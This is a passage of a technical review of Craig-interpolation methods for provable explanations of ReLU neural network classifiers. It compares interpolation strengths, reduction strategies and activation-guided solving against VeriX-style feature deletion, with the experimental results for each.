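| Label | Algorithm | Proof using x1 ≥ 1, x2 ≤ 1, x3 ≥ 3 | Proof using x1 ≥ 1, x3 ≥ 3 and the domain bound x2 ≤ 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| stronger | decomposed Farkas | x1 ≥ 1, x2 ≤ 1 and x3 ≥ 3 (5%) | x1 ≥ 1 and x3 ≥ 3 (19%) |
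| strong | Farkas | 6x1 − 4x2 + 5x3 ≥ 17 (39%) | 6x1 + 5x3 ≥ 21 (54%) |
| mid | flexible, f = 0.5 | 6x1 − 4x2 + 5x3 ≥ 8.5 (70%) | 6x1 + 5x3 ≥ 18.5 (64%) |
| weak | dual Farkas | 6x1 − 4x2 + 5x3 ≥ 0 (91%) | 6x1 + 5x3 ≥ 16 (73%) |
| weaker | dual decomposed Farkas | 6x1 − 4x2 + 5x3 ≥ 0 (91%) | 6x1 − 4x2 + 5x3 ≥ 0 or x2 > 4 (91%) |

Within a column, each formula implies the one below it. Blicha and colleagues prove the implications that involve decomposition. Every inequality in a coarser split is a sum of inequalities in a finer one, so the finer conjunction implies the coarser. For the duals, the implication reverses.

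The order from strong to weak applies only to interpolants from the same proof. The proof that uses x1 ≥ 0 has the "weak" dual Farkas interpolant 5x3 − 4x2 ≥ 0. The "strong" interpolant 6x1 + 5x3 ≥ 21, from a different proof, does not imply it, since the point (4, 4, 0) satisfies only the "strong" one. Which proof the solver happens to find can therefore matter as much as the choice of algorithm.

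Weaker interpolants also combine less well. Suppose we divide a contradictory problem into several parts, each modeling one function of a program for instance, and compute an interpolant for each part against everything else. We want these interpolants together to imply the interpolant for the combined parts. Farkas interpolants have this property, because the sum for the combined parts is the sum of the separate sums. Flexible interpolants with f above 0 do not. In one of Asadi and colleagues' examples, the contradiction has a margin of 1, and each interpolant uses a fraction f of it. Three parts can then be off by 3f in total, while the interpolant for their combination tolerates only f. Dual Farkas interpolants fail on the same example. Decomposed interpolants keep the property if the solver splits the sums for the different parts consistently.

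### Combining the cases

The Boolean part of a proof works with clauses, formulas that join atoms and negated atoms with "or". An atom is a single inequality or a true-or-false variable. The proof starts from the clauses of A, the clauses of B, and arithmetic clauses, each stating that certain inequalities cannot all be true. The resolution rule combines two clauses into a new one. It derives "C or D" from "p or C" and "not p or D", because p is either true or false. The proof is complete when a step derives the empty clause, which is false.

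In his 2003 work on model checking, McMillan gave rules that attach a partial interpolant to each clause in such a proof. The partial interpolant attached to the empty clause is the interpolant for A and B. The dual rules follow from swapping A and B and negating the result:

| Part of the proof | McMillan's rules | Dual rules |
|---|---|---|
| clause of A | the clause without the atoms that B lacks | false |
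| clause of B | true | the negation of: the clause without the atoms that A lacks |
| arithmetic clause | an arithmetic interpolant, such as Farkas | an arithmetic interpolant, such as Farkas |
| step that removes an atom found only in A | join with "or" | join with "or" |
| step that removes an atom found only in B | join with "and" | join with "and" |
| step that removes an atom found in both | join with "and" | join with "or" |

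An atom found only in B divides B into two cases, and the interpolant has to contradict B in both, so the rules join the conditions from the two cases with "and". An atom found only in A divides A into two cases, and the interpolant has to cover both, so the rules use "or". An atom found in both formulas could count as either. McMillan's rules treat it as B's and the dual rules treat it as A's, so McMillan's rules typically lead to conjunctions and the dual rules to disjunctions, as Kolárik and colleagues note.

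For example, let A contain "it rained" and "if it rained, the street is wet", and let B contain "if the street is wet, it is slippery" and "it is not slippery". Assume all three atoms also appear elsewhere in both formulas, in clauses that the proof doesn't need. McMillan's rules join A's two clauses with "and", which gives "it rained and the street is wet". The dual rules start from B's clauses and give "the street is wet or slippery". Both are interpolants, and the first implies the second.

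Asadi and colleagues use a third set of rules, due to Pavel Pudlák. When a proof step removes a shared atom p, these rules keep p in the interpolant, which then requires the partial interpolant from one branch to hold if p is false and the partial interpolant from the other branch to hold if p is true. All of these rule sets are instances of a general system by D'Silva and colleagues, which uses labels on the atoms to determine how each step joins the partial interpolants.

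Any arithmetic algorithm can be combined with any choice of Boolean rules. McMillan's rules join partial interpolants with "and" and "or" but never negate them, so weakening the interpolant of any arithmetic clause can only weaken the final formula. If one arithmetic algorithm gives stronger interpolants than another for each clause, it therefore also gives a stronger interpolant for the whole proof. USI's guide gives two interpolants for the same problem, computed with different strength factors. They have the same arrangement of "and" and "or", but thresholds such as y ≥ 4 in the stronger formula drop to values such as y ≥ 1.00003 in the weaker one.

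The two sets of Boolean rules differ less when explaining a single sample point than they do in general. A consists of bounds such as x1 ≥ 1, which usually do not occur in B. All the case distinctions come from the network's ReLUs, which belong to B, so both sets join the cases with "and". If the single cases use Farkas, flexible or dual Farkas interpolants, the result is a conjunction of linear inequalities, so its region is convex. Labbaf and colleagues likewise observe that their weak algorithm produces large but convex impact spaces. The region of c1 in the small network also happens to be convex, but a single interpolant of this kind cannot fill a class region that is not convex. Disjunctions arise from the dual decomposed algorithm, from sample values at the edge of their domain, or from a more complicated A, such as an existing explanation that contains "or".

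### How proofs determine the size of the formula

Each resolution step adds one "and" or "or" to the interpolant. If the solver stores repeated parts only once, the interpolant is about as large as the proof, apart from the size of the arithmetic inequalities. The interpolant can be exponentially larger when written out in full, because a proof may use the same derived clause many times. The proof's size can also be exponential in the number of ReLUs, since in the worst case the solver has to refute every combination of on and off ReLUs.

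Much of the resulting formula may be redundant. The stronger of the two interpolants in USI's guide contains twelve inequalities, but it is equivalent to "x ≥ 3 and (x ≥ 4 or y ≥ 4)", which has three. The rules copy the structure of the proof, including its repetitions, and any simplification happens in a later step.

Different proofs of the same fact also give formulas of different shapes. For the small network, the solver can refute the case where h2 is on without using the outputs. That case requires −x1 + x2 − x3 > 0, which contradicts x1 − x2 + x3 ≥ 3 from A. This proof is shorter than the one with the weights 6, 4 and 5. Its Farkas interpolant is x1 − x2 + x3 ≥ 3, which covers 32% of the cube, and its dual is x2 ≤ x1 + x3, which covers 83%. The dual describes the inputs for which h2 is off. It misses the inputs where h2 is on but too small to change the class, because the proof does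 not determine how large h2 would have to be.

Solvers probably find this kind of proof for larger networks too. Once a sample point fixes all the inputs, the value of every hidden unit follows. The solver can refute the wrong state of each unit in turn, "on" for units that are off at the sample point and "off" for those that are on, and then refute each competing class. The interpolant should then contain one inequality per hidden unit and one per competing class. The average sizes that Labbaf and colleagues report for their strong algorithm fit this almost exactly:

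| Network | Hidden units | Competing classes | Sum | Average number of inequalities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heart attack | 50 | 1 | 51 | 51.0 |
| obesity | 40 | 6 | 46 | 45.8 |
| handwritten digits | 200 | 9 | 209 | 209.0 |

They do not comment on the pattern, and matching counts do not prove what the inequalities are. But the explanation also accounts for the other algorithms' results. A decomposed interpolant consists of the sample's own bounds. With dozens of units that weight the features in different directions, some refutations need x ≥ s and others x ≤ s, where x is a feature and s is its value in the sample. Their conjunction fixes x at s, which would explain why the stronger algorithm returned only the sample point. A dual decomposed interpolant instead turns each refutation into an "or" over all the domain bounds it used. For the 784-pixel digit network, the weaker algorithm produced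 formulas with more than 67,000 inequalities on average, or roughly 320 per refutation.

Splitting sums does not always make formulas longer. Asadi and colleagues compared decomposed and ordinary Farkas interpolants on 514 formulas from program verification. The decomposed version had more parts joined by "and" at the top level in 270 cases and fewer in 25. Yet it contained fewer distinct inequalities in almost a third of the cases, which suggests that the same small pieces recur in many refutations while the full sums rarely do. Alt found that the choice of Boolean rules also affects size. In experiments that combined these rules with interpolation for equalities between function terms, the interpolants were smaller only when the two algorithms had matching strengths.

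If the inequalities record the state of each hidden unit, the weak algorithm's explanation cannot extend beyond the inputs that share the sample point's activation pattern, meaning which units are on and which are off. This makes little difference in the small network, where the explanation covers 83% of the cube instead of 91%. A network with 50 hidden units may have very many activation patterns, and the explanation would then stop at the edge of one linear piece even where the class continues far beyond it.

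## What formulas come out of real classifiers, and how do they compare with other provable explanations?

Labbaf and colleagues computed their interpolants with SpEXplAIn, a prototype tool that encodes a trained ReLU network and a sample point as formulas and passes them to the solver OpenSMT. They tested it on three networks:

| Network | Input features | Classes | Units in hidden layers | Sample points |
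|---|---|---|---|---|
| heart attack | 13 medical indicators | 2 | 50 | 303 |
| obesity | 15 facts about eating habits and physical condition | 7 | 10, 20 and 10 | 50 |
| handwritten digits | 784 pixels | 10 | 200 | 50 |

The digits come from MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale images. Each run applied one configuration to all sample points of a dataset and had a two-hour limit. That allows about 24 seconds per patient for the heart-attack data and 144 seconds per sample for the other two datasets, so a solver that timed out might have finished with more time.

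The tool has three strategies, and users can apply several in sequence. *Generalize* computes an interpolant from a sample point or from an existing explanation. *Reduce* deletes constraints that aren't necessary for the guarantee. *Capture* computes an interpolant for a few chosen features and keeps the others at the sample's values.

### Generalize

A feature counts as relaxed if the explanation no longer fixes it at the sample's value. For each interpolation algorithm, the table gives the average share of relaxed features, the average number of terms (inequalities or equations) and the average time per sample:

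| Algorithm | Heart attack | Obesity | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| stronger | 0%, 20.1 terms, 0.03 s | 0%, 29.0 terms, 0.30 s | 0%, 927.3 terms, 9.17 s |
| strong | 97%, 51.0 terms, 0.04 s | 72%, 45.8 terms, 0.30 s | 100%, 209.0 terms, 10.12 s |
| mid | 100%, 51.0 terms, 0.04 s | 100%, 45.8 terms, 0.34 s | 100%, 209.0 terms, 10.25 s |
| weak | 100%, 51.0 terms, 0.04 s | 100%, 46.1 terms, 0.30 s | 100%, 209.0 terms, 10.42 s |
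| weaker | 100%, 198.2 terms, 0.04 s | 100%, 64.1 terms, 0.42 s | 100%, 67,330.6 terms, 10.55 s |

The algorithms differ little in time, presumably because the solver spends most of it finding the proof and very little reading off the interpolant.

The "stronger" algorithm relaxed nothing on any dataset, which is valid because the sample point is itself an interpolant. Adding a third hidden unit, ReLU(x1 − x2 + x3 − 3.5), to the small network shows how this happens. At the sample point (1, 1, 3), the unit's input is −0.5, so it is off. Refuting the case where it is on requires x1 ≤ 1, x2 ≥ 1 and x3 ≤ 3. The case where h2 is on contributes the opposite bounds, x1 ≥ 1, x2 ≤ 1 and x3 ≥ 3. The decomposed algorithm keeps all six bounds as separate constraints, and together they allow only the sample point.

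The term counts fit this account. Fixing a feature takes two bounds if its value lies strictly inside the allowed range, but only one if the value is at either end, because the domain already limits the other side. A black pixel has the lowest possible value, so "pixel ≤ 0" fixes it. An average of 927.3 bounds for 784 pixels would mean that about 143 pixels per image are neither fully black nor fully white, which is plausible for a pen stroke on a black background.

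At the other extreme, the "weaker" algorithm relaxed every feature, but its formulas for the digits were unreadable. In their later description of the tool, Kolárik and colleagues list only the three algorithms between these extremes.

The share of relaxed features is a crude measure because it counts a feature that can barely change the same as one that can take any value. In the small network, the strong interpolant 6x1 − 4x2 + 5x3 ≥ 17 relaxes all three features, yet x2 cannot rise above 1 unless x1 or x3 rises. The 97% and 100% in the table therefore don't measure how large the regions are.

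### Reduce

If an explanation is a list of constraints joined by "and", deleting one never shrinks the region it covers. The explanation stays sound as long as the remaining constraints still contradict formula B. Suppose Generalize returns "x1 − x2 + x3 ≥ 3 and 2x1 + x3 ≥ 5" for the original small network, with one inequality for each hidden unit's state. The first inequality keeps h2 off, which alone guarantees class c1, so Reduce can delete the second. The region then grows from 30% to 32% of the cube. Reduce could not delete the first inequality instead, because the point (2.5, 4, 0) satisfies the second but gets class c2.

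The ordinary version of Reduce asks the solver for an unsatisfiable core, which may still contain redundant constraints. The irreducible version continues until no further constraint can go. For the heart-attack network, the averages are:

| Algorithm | Generalize alone | With ordinary Reduce | With irreducible Reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| stronger | 20.1 terms, 0.03 s | 20.1 terms, 0.03 s | 9.5 terms, 3.14 s |
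| strong | 51.0 terms, 0.04 s | 44.6 terms, 0.83 s | 3.8 terms, 16.77 s |
| mid | 51.0 terms, 0.04 s | 39.4 terms, 0.66 s | 4.6 terms, 11.80 s |
| weak | 51.0 terms, 0.04 s | 38.8 terms, 0.56 s | 6.4 terms, 7.95 s |
| weaker | 198.2 terms, 0.04 s | 197.9 terms, 0.08 s | 25.9 terms, 7.14 s |

Irreducible reduction shortens the strong explanations from 51 inequalities to about four, but takes roughly 400 times as long. If the 51 inequalities record the states of the 50 hidden units and the comparison with the competing class, as the previous section suggested, then about four of them are enough to guarantee the class. Most units can then switch on or off without changing the class, so the reduced explanation can cover many activation patterns instead of one.

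Reduction also changes how explanations rank by strength. Labbaf and colleagues found that a reduced strong explanation and an unreduced weak one often overlap without either containing the other. Reduction makes even the "stronger" explanations useful, because deleting half of the sample's bounds turns a single point into a box with one-sided ranges, such as "x1 ≥ 1 and x3 ≥ 3" in the small network.

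Generalize is fast because formula A fixes every input, so the value of every hidden unit can be computed directly. Reduce is slower because, to check a reduced explanation, the solver must reason about a whole region in which many units can be either on or off. For the obesity network, ordinary Reduce took between 8 and 35 seconds per sample for every algorithm except "stronger", and removed only three to six terms. The irreducible version timed out for all five algorithms.

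On the digits, ordinary Reduce finished only for the "stronger" explanations, where the region is a single point and the check is easy, and it removed nothing from them. The irreducible version never finished. The shortest and most general formulas therefore exist only for the smallest of the three problems. Labbaf and colleagues also tried the built-in simplification commands of Z3 and cvc5, two widely used SMT solvers, and found them insufficient.

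### Capture

Capture uses the option, described earlier, of moving some of the sample's equations from A to B. To study x1 and x3 in the small network, we move x2 = 1 to B. In the case where h2 is on, B's inequality 6x1 − 4x2 + 5x3 < 0 then becomes 6x1 + 5x3 < 4. The weak algorithm negates this and returns

6x1 + 5x3 ≥ 4,

and the complete explanation adds "and x2 = 1". Within the square of allowed values for x1 and x3, the formula covers 98% of the area, which is exactly the part where the network predicts c1 when x2 is 1. The strong algorithm returns 6x1 + 5x3 ≥ 21 and covers 54%.

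For the heart-attack network, Labbaf and colleagues applied Capture to pairs of features such as age and cholesterol, with the other 11 features fixed at the patient's values. The resulting formulas followed the network's decision boundary closely in the slices they plotted. They write that some of the relations resemble real-world phenomena, such as a high risk at higher ages and lower blood pressure. But the blood pressure relation is surprising, because doctors usually count high blood pressure as a risk factor. The formula guarantees what the network does for that slice of patients, but the network may still be medically wrong.

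One could also run Generalize on all features and then look at a slice of the result. Without reduction, both routes give the same region within the slice. After irreducible reduction, Capture does better:

| Pair of features | Capture covers more | Equal | Capture covers less | Neither contains the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| age and cholesterol | 65% | 0% | 0% | 35% |
| chest pain and number of major vessels | 89% | 5% | 0% | 6% |
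| age and blood pressure | 84% | 0% | 0% | 16% |

A likely reason is that a reduced Generalize explanation must keep enough constraints to guarantee the class for all values of the other features, and these constraints also exclude part of the slice. With ordinary Reduce, the advantage disappears. For age and cholesterol, Capture then covered more in 8% of cases and less in 41%.

Reduction is also faster with Capture. On the heart-attack data, the irreducible version took 2.5 seconds and left 9.4 terms on average, compared with 7.9 seconds and 17.4 terms for the sliced Generalize explanations. A Capture formula starts with 11 equations for the fixed features, so an average of 9.4 terms means that the reduction freed some of those features too. On the digits, ordinary Reduce timed out with Generalize but finished in 47 seconds with Capture. The formula still had 835 terms on average, most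 of them presumably equations that fix single pixels.

### Deleting features one at a time

The usual way to compute an abductive explanation is deletion. The algorithm starts with every feature fixed at the sample's value and frees one feature at a time. After each step, a verifier (a solver for questions about neural networks) checks whether the freed features can take values that change the class. If they can, the algorithm fixes the latest feature again. One pass gives a minimal explanation, because a feature that had to be fixed when few others were free must also be fixed when more are free.

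The formula depends on the order in which the algorithm tries the features. In the small network, any two of the sample's three equations are enough but no single one is, so the algorithm leaves the first feature it tries free and fixes the other two. Trying x2 first gives "x1 = 1 and x3 = 3", while trying x1 first gives "x2 = 1 and x3 = 3".

Extra information can eliminate some of these checks. Kolárik and colleagues describe a method that looks for pairs of features that can alter the class when changed together. Once the algorithm has freed one feature of such a pair, it must fix the other, without another check. In the small network every pair has this property, so a program given these pairs needs only one successful check.

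*VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) introduced VeriX, which runs deletion with the verifier Marabou. Each freed feature can move only a limited distance from its sample value, 5% in the digit experiments, so the explanations are distance-restricted. VeriX starts by freeing the pixels whose changes affect the network's confidence least. On the digits, it fixed 181 of 784 pixels on average and took 175 seconds per image. With a random order, it fixed 294. Many of the fixed pixels lie in the black background, because white pixels there could turn the digit into another one.

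The distance limit strongly affects VeriX's result. For one image of a zero, a limit of 1% let VeriX free every pixel, since no change that small can alter the class. An interpolant needs no such limit, because its guarantee covers the whole feature space. But VeriX also provides counterexamples, which an interpolant does not. Each failed check yields an input with a different class, which shows why the pixel has to stay fixed.

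Faster heuristic methods use sampling to find sets of supposedly sufficient pixels, but don't prove that they are sufficient. One of these methods, Anchors, took 13 seconds per digit. When Wu and colleagues overlaid other images on the pixels outside Anchors' explanations, only 37 of 100 explanations remained valid through 1,000 such changes.

### Fewer checks and smaller networks

VeriX+, introduced by Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, reduces the number of checks by testing features in batches. It starts by checking whether half of the features can be freed at once. If the check succeeds, the whole batch is freed. Otherwise, the method splits the batch and continues. In the best case, two checks are enough for the entire image, but if every feature has to stay fixed, the method needs more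 checks than deletion. It also tests the most likely competing classes first, so that failing checks end early.

VeriX+ orders the features by computing, for each pixel, how low the score of the predicted class could fall if only that pixel varied within the distance limit. It starts with the pixels that could lower the score least. For a convolutional network that classifies traffic signs, the improvements together cut the average time from 1,898 to 251 seconds and the number of fixed pixels from 569 to 356. For a fully connected digit network, the time fell from 92 to 28 seconds, but the number of fixed pixels hardly changed.

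*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) refines this search by stopping the binary search once the batches are small, because further halving rarely finds more features to free. *FAME* (2026) presents the search with a verifier that can be swapped for another. The choice of verifier affects the length of the explanation. When Wu and colleagues replaced Marabou with a faster verifier that cannot always reach an answer, VeriX took 106 seconds per digit but fixed 331 pixels. The guarantee still held because VeriX fixes a feature whenever the verifier reaches no answer.

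*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) reduces the number of checks to the logarithm of the number of features, but only for networks that process each feature separately and add up the results. Verification does not yet scale to state-of-the-art models, which the paper lists as a limitation and which affects every method in this family.

Another approach reduces the computation needed for each check. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, merge hidden units that behave similarly and bound the error this causes. The smaller network outputs a range for each class score that always contains the original network's score. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class, the fixed features are sufficient in the original network too.

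Their toy network has three inputs between 0 and 1 and three hidden units. At the input (0, 1, 1), its two class scores are 15 and 46, so it predicts the second class. To test whether the second and third features are sufficient for this prediction, they let the first vary and merge all the hidden units into one. The scores then lie in the ranges 12 to 28 and 31 to 59, which don't overlap, so the two features are sufficient. With only the third feature fixed, the ranges are 4 to 28 and 17 to 59. These do overlap, but the overlap could come from either the original network or the merging.

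To check whether a feature must stay fixed, the algorithm takes an input that changes the class in the small network and runs it through the original. If the class changes there too, the feature must stay fixed. Otherwise the algorithm splits some merged units and tries again. In the toy example, merging only two units gives the ranges 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, so the third feature alone is sufficient.

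This method ends with the same minimal explanation as ordinary deletion. Bassan and colleagues report that the average time per image fell by 41% for digits, from 208 to 122 seconds, and by 56% for traffic signs, from six and a half hours to just under three. The method's advantage is larger under a time limit, because an unfinished explanation is still sound but fixes more pixels than necessary. After 100 seconds, the average explanation of a digit fixed 204 pixels, compared with 409 for deletion.

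### One solver call against many

For interval explanations, Kolárik and colleagues describe a greedy algorithm that starts from a minimal abductive explanation and widens the range of each fixed feature in turn as far as the verifier allows, preferably by binary search. The resulting box depends on the order of the features, as in the earlier example of the small network. The available program handled decision trees rather than neural networks, so Labbaf and colleagues wrote their own version with Marabou. They strictly limited the number of attempts to widen each range, so a longer search might have found larger boxes.

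They compared the methods on the heart-attack network, using the weak algorithm for the interpolants:

| Explanation | Features relaxed | Terms | Solver calls | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| abductive | 38% | 8.1 | 13 | 0.08 s |
| interval, starting from abductive | 79% | 9.3 | 40.4 | 0.53 s |
| interpolant, starting from the sample | 100% | 51.0 | 1 | 0.04 s |
| interpolant, starting from abductive | 100% | 45.3 | 1 | 0.39 s |
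| interpolant, starting from interval | 100% | 63.5 | 1 | 2.53 s |

The call counts for the last two rows evidently cover only the interpolation, since computing the starting explanation also takes calls. The 13 calls for abductive explanations are one per feature, which is all that deletion needs. Labbaf and colleagues write that rival methods might need exponentially many calls, but this is true only of some tasks, such as finding the explanation with the fewest features by exhaustive search.

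Generalize is faster here because it needs only one call, even though that call takes about 40 milliseconds, compared with 6 for an average call in the abductive method. Deletion continues until it has proved that no fixed feature is superfluous, while Generalize uses the result of its first proof. Making that result irreducible takes about 8 seconds for the weak algorithm, 15 times as long as computing an interval explanation.

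Labbaf and colleagues tested whether the interpolant's region contained the interval explanation's box or the reverse, and consistently found that neither contained the other. One region can still be much larger than the other. In the small network, the interpolant x2 ≤ x1 + x3 covers 83% of the cube and the box "x1 ≥ 1 and x3 ≥ 2" covers 38%, but (1, 4, 2) is only in the box and (0, 0, 0) is only in the interpolant's region.

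Their tables don't include the volumes that the explanations cover. The evidence that interpolants cover more comes from the share of relaxed features and from two-dimensional pictures, in which the interpolants usually occupy a larger area. These pictures are projections of a 13-dimensional region, and a projection can be large even if the region is thin. For example, the "weaker" explanations filled the whole picture but not the feature space.

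An interpolant computed from an existing explanation has to contain that explanation, which makes the comparison clearer. Labbaf and colleagues confirmed that interpolants computed from interval explanations covered strictly larger regions than the explanations themselves. However, these interpolants take more time to compute and have longer formulas.

### Input size and depth

To test how the methods scale, Labbaf and colleagues trained digit-classification networks with two hidden layers of 50 units on images resized to between 10 × 10 and 50 × 50 pixels. VeriX makes one check per pixel, or 2,500 for the largest images, so its running time rose steeply with image size. Generalize's running time stayed relatively stable.

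In a second experiment, they varied the number of hidden layers from one to four, with 50 units in each. This time Generalize's running time grew faster than VeriX's, which grew moderately. They suspect this is because their general-purpose solver lacks the shortcuts that Marabou uses for neural networks. The later neuron-activation method targets this weakness.

Generalize's advantage for large inputs is over the original VeriX, although VeriX+ had already appeared and was up to ten times as fast as VeriX on digits. Generalize took about 10 seconds per digit and VeriX+ about 28, but on different networks and computers. Times for the same method can vary widely between experiments. VeriX averaged 175 seconds per digit in its 2022 experiments, and Wu and colleagues measured 92 seconds two years later. The outputs also differ, since VeriX+ returns a minimal list of pixels with a guarantee for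 small changes to the others, while Generalize returns 209 inequalities that hold for arbitrarily large changes within the feature space. A direct test against VeriX+ or its successors would show how much of the advantage remains.

### Outside checks

Labbaf and colleagues have published their code and an archive that they say lets others reproduce all their tables. So far, most of the published results come from the group itself. The University of Lugano's project page for *SpEXplAIn* lists two papers, both by members of the group. *Using Craig Interpolation for Explanation of Neural Networks*, a 2026 workshop abstract by Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, restates the original study without new measurements. The university also maintains a page of experiments, which adds two colour-image datasets, CIFAR10 and the traffic signs of GTSRB, to the original three datasets.

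Neither page mentions a replication or critique by outsiders. An independent comparison would be especially useful for interval explanations, because the group wrote both programs it compared and chose the limit on the interval search.

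## Can the method reach deep networks?

Generalize slowed down sharply when Labbaf and colleagues went from one hidden layer to four. The solver spends the extra time searching for a proof, even though a sample point determines the value of every hidden unit, however many layers there are.

### Why depth slows the solver

The solver must decide whether each ReLU is on or off. A network with 14 hidden layers of 50 units has 700 ReLUs, and so 2^700 combinations. With only one hidden layer, this causes little difficulty, because the inputs directly determine each unit's weighted sum. If the solver guesses the wrong state for a unit, the guess immediately contradicts the inputs, and the solver can correct it permanently.

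In a deeper network, the weighted sum of a unit in the fifth layer depends on the first four layers. If the solver starts with that unit and guesses wrong, no contradiction appears until it has settled the units that feed into that unit. Meanwhile, it makes more guesses, some of them also wrong. The eventual contradiction may involve dozens of guesses, and then it rules out only that combination.

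The direct encoding does not prevent this. Constraints joined by "and" have no order, so the formula does not specify which layer comes first. It also omits the units' states at the sample point. Kolárik and colleagues attribute the method's poor scaling to this missing information, and their 2026 paper on neuron activations supplies it.

Methods that free one feature at a time have a harder problem, because they must check whether any input in a whole region changes the class. Bassan and colleagues point out that such checks are NP-complete, so every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. For a single sample point, a better search order can avoid most of the work.

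### Suggesting activations

Kolárik and colleagues first run the network on the sample point and record the state of each hidden unit. They pass these states to the solver as guiding constraints, which the solver tries first but may abandon. For the small network and the sample point (1, 1, 3), the guiding constraints are 2x1 + x3 > 0 and −x1 + x2 − x3 ≤ 0. In a deeper network, the list of constraints runs from the first hidden layer to the last.

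For each guiding constraint, the solver creates a new true-or-false variable g and adds the clause "not g, or the constraint holds". Whenever it has to guess, it sets the first undecided g to true. Once every g is decided, it guesses by its usual rules. It still draws consequences and learns from contradictions in the same way.

These additions cannot make the explanation wrong. A satisfiable formula stays satisfiable, because every g can be false. The new variables also cannot appear in the interpolant. Each g occurs only as "not g", and a resolution step can remove "not g" only by using a clause that contains g. No such clause exists, so a proof that ends in the empty clause never uses the additions. For neural networks, the solver does not need the new variables, because the constraints already occur as atoms in the encoding.

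With this order, the solver starts from the sample's activation pattern and soon reaches a contradiction between the outputs and the condition "another class wins". It still has to rule out the opposite state of each unit, but each refutation should be short because the inputs and earlier layers already determine that unit's weighted sum. The result should be the kind of proof that the term counts in the earlier experiments suggested.

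The solver MathSAT5 already accepted a restricted form of such hints. Kolárik and colleagues report that the general form, in Z3 and OpenSMT, sped up the computation of explanations by orders of magnitude.

### Fixing activations

Guidance leaves all the cases in the formula. The alternative is to fix a unit by encoding only the branch of its ReLU that applies at the sample point. If we fix both units of the small network at (1, 1, 3), h1 becomes 2x1 + x3 and h2 becomes 0. The formula then describes a restricted network with outputs 2x1 + x3 and −2x1 − x3.

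An explanation of the restricted network can be wrong about the original. The restricted network assigns c1 to the entire cube, but the original assigns c2 to (0, 4, 0), where h2 is on. The method therefore records the conditions under which each fixed unit really is in its assumed state. In the example, these configuration constraints are

2x1 + x3 > 0 and −x1 + x2 − x3 ≤ 0.

The final explanation joins them with the explanation of the restricted network.

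This is sound by Theorem 1 in the paper. Let N be a network that assigns class c to the sample point s, N′ the restricted network, and C the configuration constraints. If E′ is an explanation of c for N′ and holds at s, then "E′ and C" is an explanation of c for N.

To prove this, we compare N and N′ layer by layer on any allowed input that satisfies both E′ and C. Both networks start from the same input values. If all the units in one layer have the same values in both networks, then so do the weighted sums in the next layer. A free unit applies the same ReLU in both networks. A fixed unit is in its assumed state because C holds, so the branch kept in N′ gives the same value as the full ReLU in N. The outputs therefore agree. Since E′ holds, N′ assigns class c to this input, and so does N. "E′ and C" is satisfiable because s satisfies both parts.

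The published proof treats "N and C" as equivalent to N′, but the formula for N′ also accepts the input (0, 4, 0) with h2 = 0, which violates C. The theorem still holds because the proof only needs "N and C" to imply N′, which it does.

Fixing a unit is a poor choice when its weighted sum at the sample point is close to zero. A tiny change to the input could switch the unit, and the explanation would not extend past the point where it switches. Kolárik and colleagues suggest leaving such units free, for example when the sum is within 0.001 of zero.

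### Leaving the relevant units free

If the method fixes every unit, the explanation cannot leave the sample's activation pattern. A hybrid version is meant to free only the units that matter for the class. It uses projected gradient descent to search for an adversarial example, an input close to the sample that the network puts in another class. Each step of the search moves the input in a direction that makes the original class less likely, then brings it back into a small neighbourhood of the sample. The hybrid method then frees every unit whose state differs between the sample and the adversarial example, and fixes all the others.

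In the small network, (0, 4, 3) gets class c2, because 6x1 − 4x2 + 5x3 is −1 there. h2 is on at this point but off at (1, 1, 3), while h1 is on at both. The hybrid method would fix h1 and leave h2 free. The only configuration constraint would then be 2x1 + x3 > 0, which excludes just the corner (0, 0, 0) from the class region. An explanation could therefore cover practically all of the 91% of the cube that belongs to c1. Fixing h2 as well limits it to 83%.

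In a network with several hidden layers, a fixed unit may depend on free units in earlier layers. Its configuration constraint then contains their if-then-else terms, so the region it describes need not be convex.

### The experiments

Kolárik and colleagues compared four configurations:

| Configuration | Guided units | Fixed units |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | none | none |
| Guide-all | all | none |
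| Fix-all | none | all |
| Hybrid | all | those with the same state at the sample and the adversarial example |

Direct is the original method of Labbaf and colleagues. For each of five datasets, Kolárik and colleagues chose 100 sample points at random and trained fully connected networks of increasing depth, with 50 units in each hidden layer:

| Dataset | Inputs | Classes | Hidden layers | Time limit per explanation |
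|---|---|---|---|---|
| heart attack | 13 | 2 | 1 to 8 | 5 minutes |
| obesity | 15 | 7 | 1 to 8 | 5 minutes |
| handwritten digits (MNIST) | 784 | 10 | 1 to 14 | 10 minutes |
| colour images (CIFAR10) | 3,072 | 10 | 1 to 14 | 10 minutes |
| traffic signs (GTSRB) | 3,072 | 43 | 1 to 14 | 15 minutes |

The medical networks stop at eight layers because training often failed to converge beyond that.

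The score is PAR-2, an average running time that counts each timeout as twice the time limit. On the digits, a score of 20 minutes means every run timed out. If half the runs took one minute and the other half timed out, the score would be 10.5 minutes. Because PAR-2 combines speed and reliability, a middling score can come from many slow runs or from a few timeouts.

Direct never finished beyond four hidden layers. Guide-all also encodes the whole network but did much better, so a large part of Direct's difficulty comes from the order of the search. Fix-all was the fastest on the medical data and the traffic signs but ran into timeouts on the deeper networks for MNIST and CIFAR10. Kolárik and colleagues attribute these timeouts to OpenSMT's simplex algorithm, which comes close to its worst case on the heavily restricted problem. Hybrid avoided this and was usually the best or second-best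 configuration.

The choice of interpolation algorithm made little difference to how running times grew, except for Hybrid with the "weaker" algorithm, which produced many non-convex constraints. The "stronger" algorithm was the fastest but again usually returned only the sample point. Kolárik and colleagues therefore used the "strong" algorithm for most of their comparisons.

They also ran VeriX, which frees one feature at a time, in its most thorough and its fastest settings, letting each freed feature move by up to 0.5%, 5% or 100% of its range. VeriX was much slower than the new configurations on the images, which have hundreds or thousands of features to test. On the heart-attack data, which has only 13 features, it was slightly faster than all the new configurations. VeriX also did better when features could move further, presumably because it then finds inputs of another class more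 easily.

An appendix repeats the comparison for networks with 200 units per hidden layer. More methods timed out, and only some could explain networks of every depth. Fix-all still scaled very well on the traffic signs. VeriX failed on most of the image networks but performed well on the medical ones, so deletion remains a strong competitor on data with few features, even when the networks are wider.

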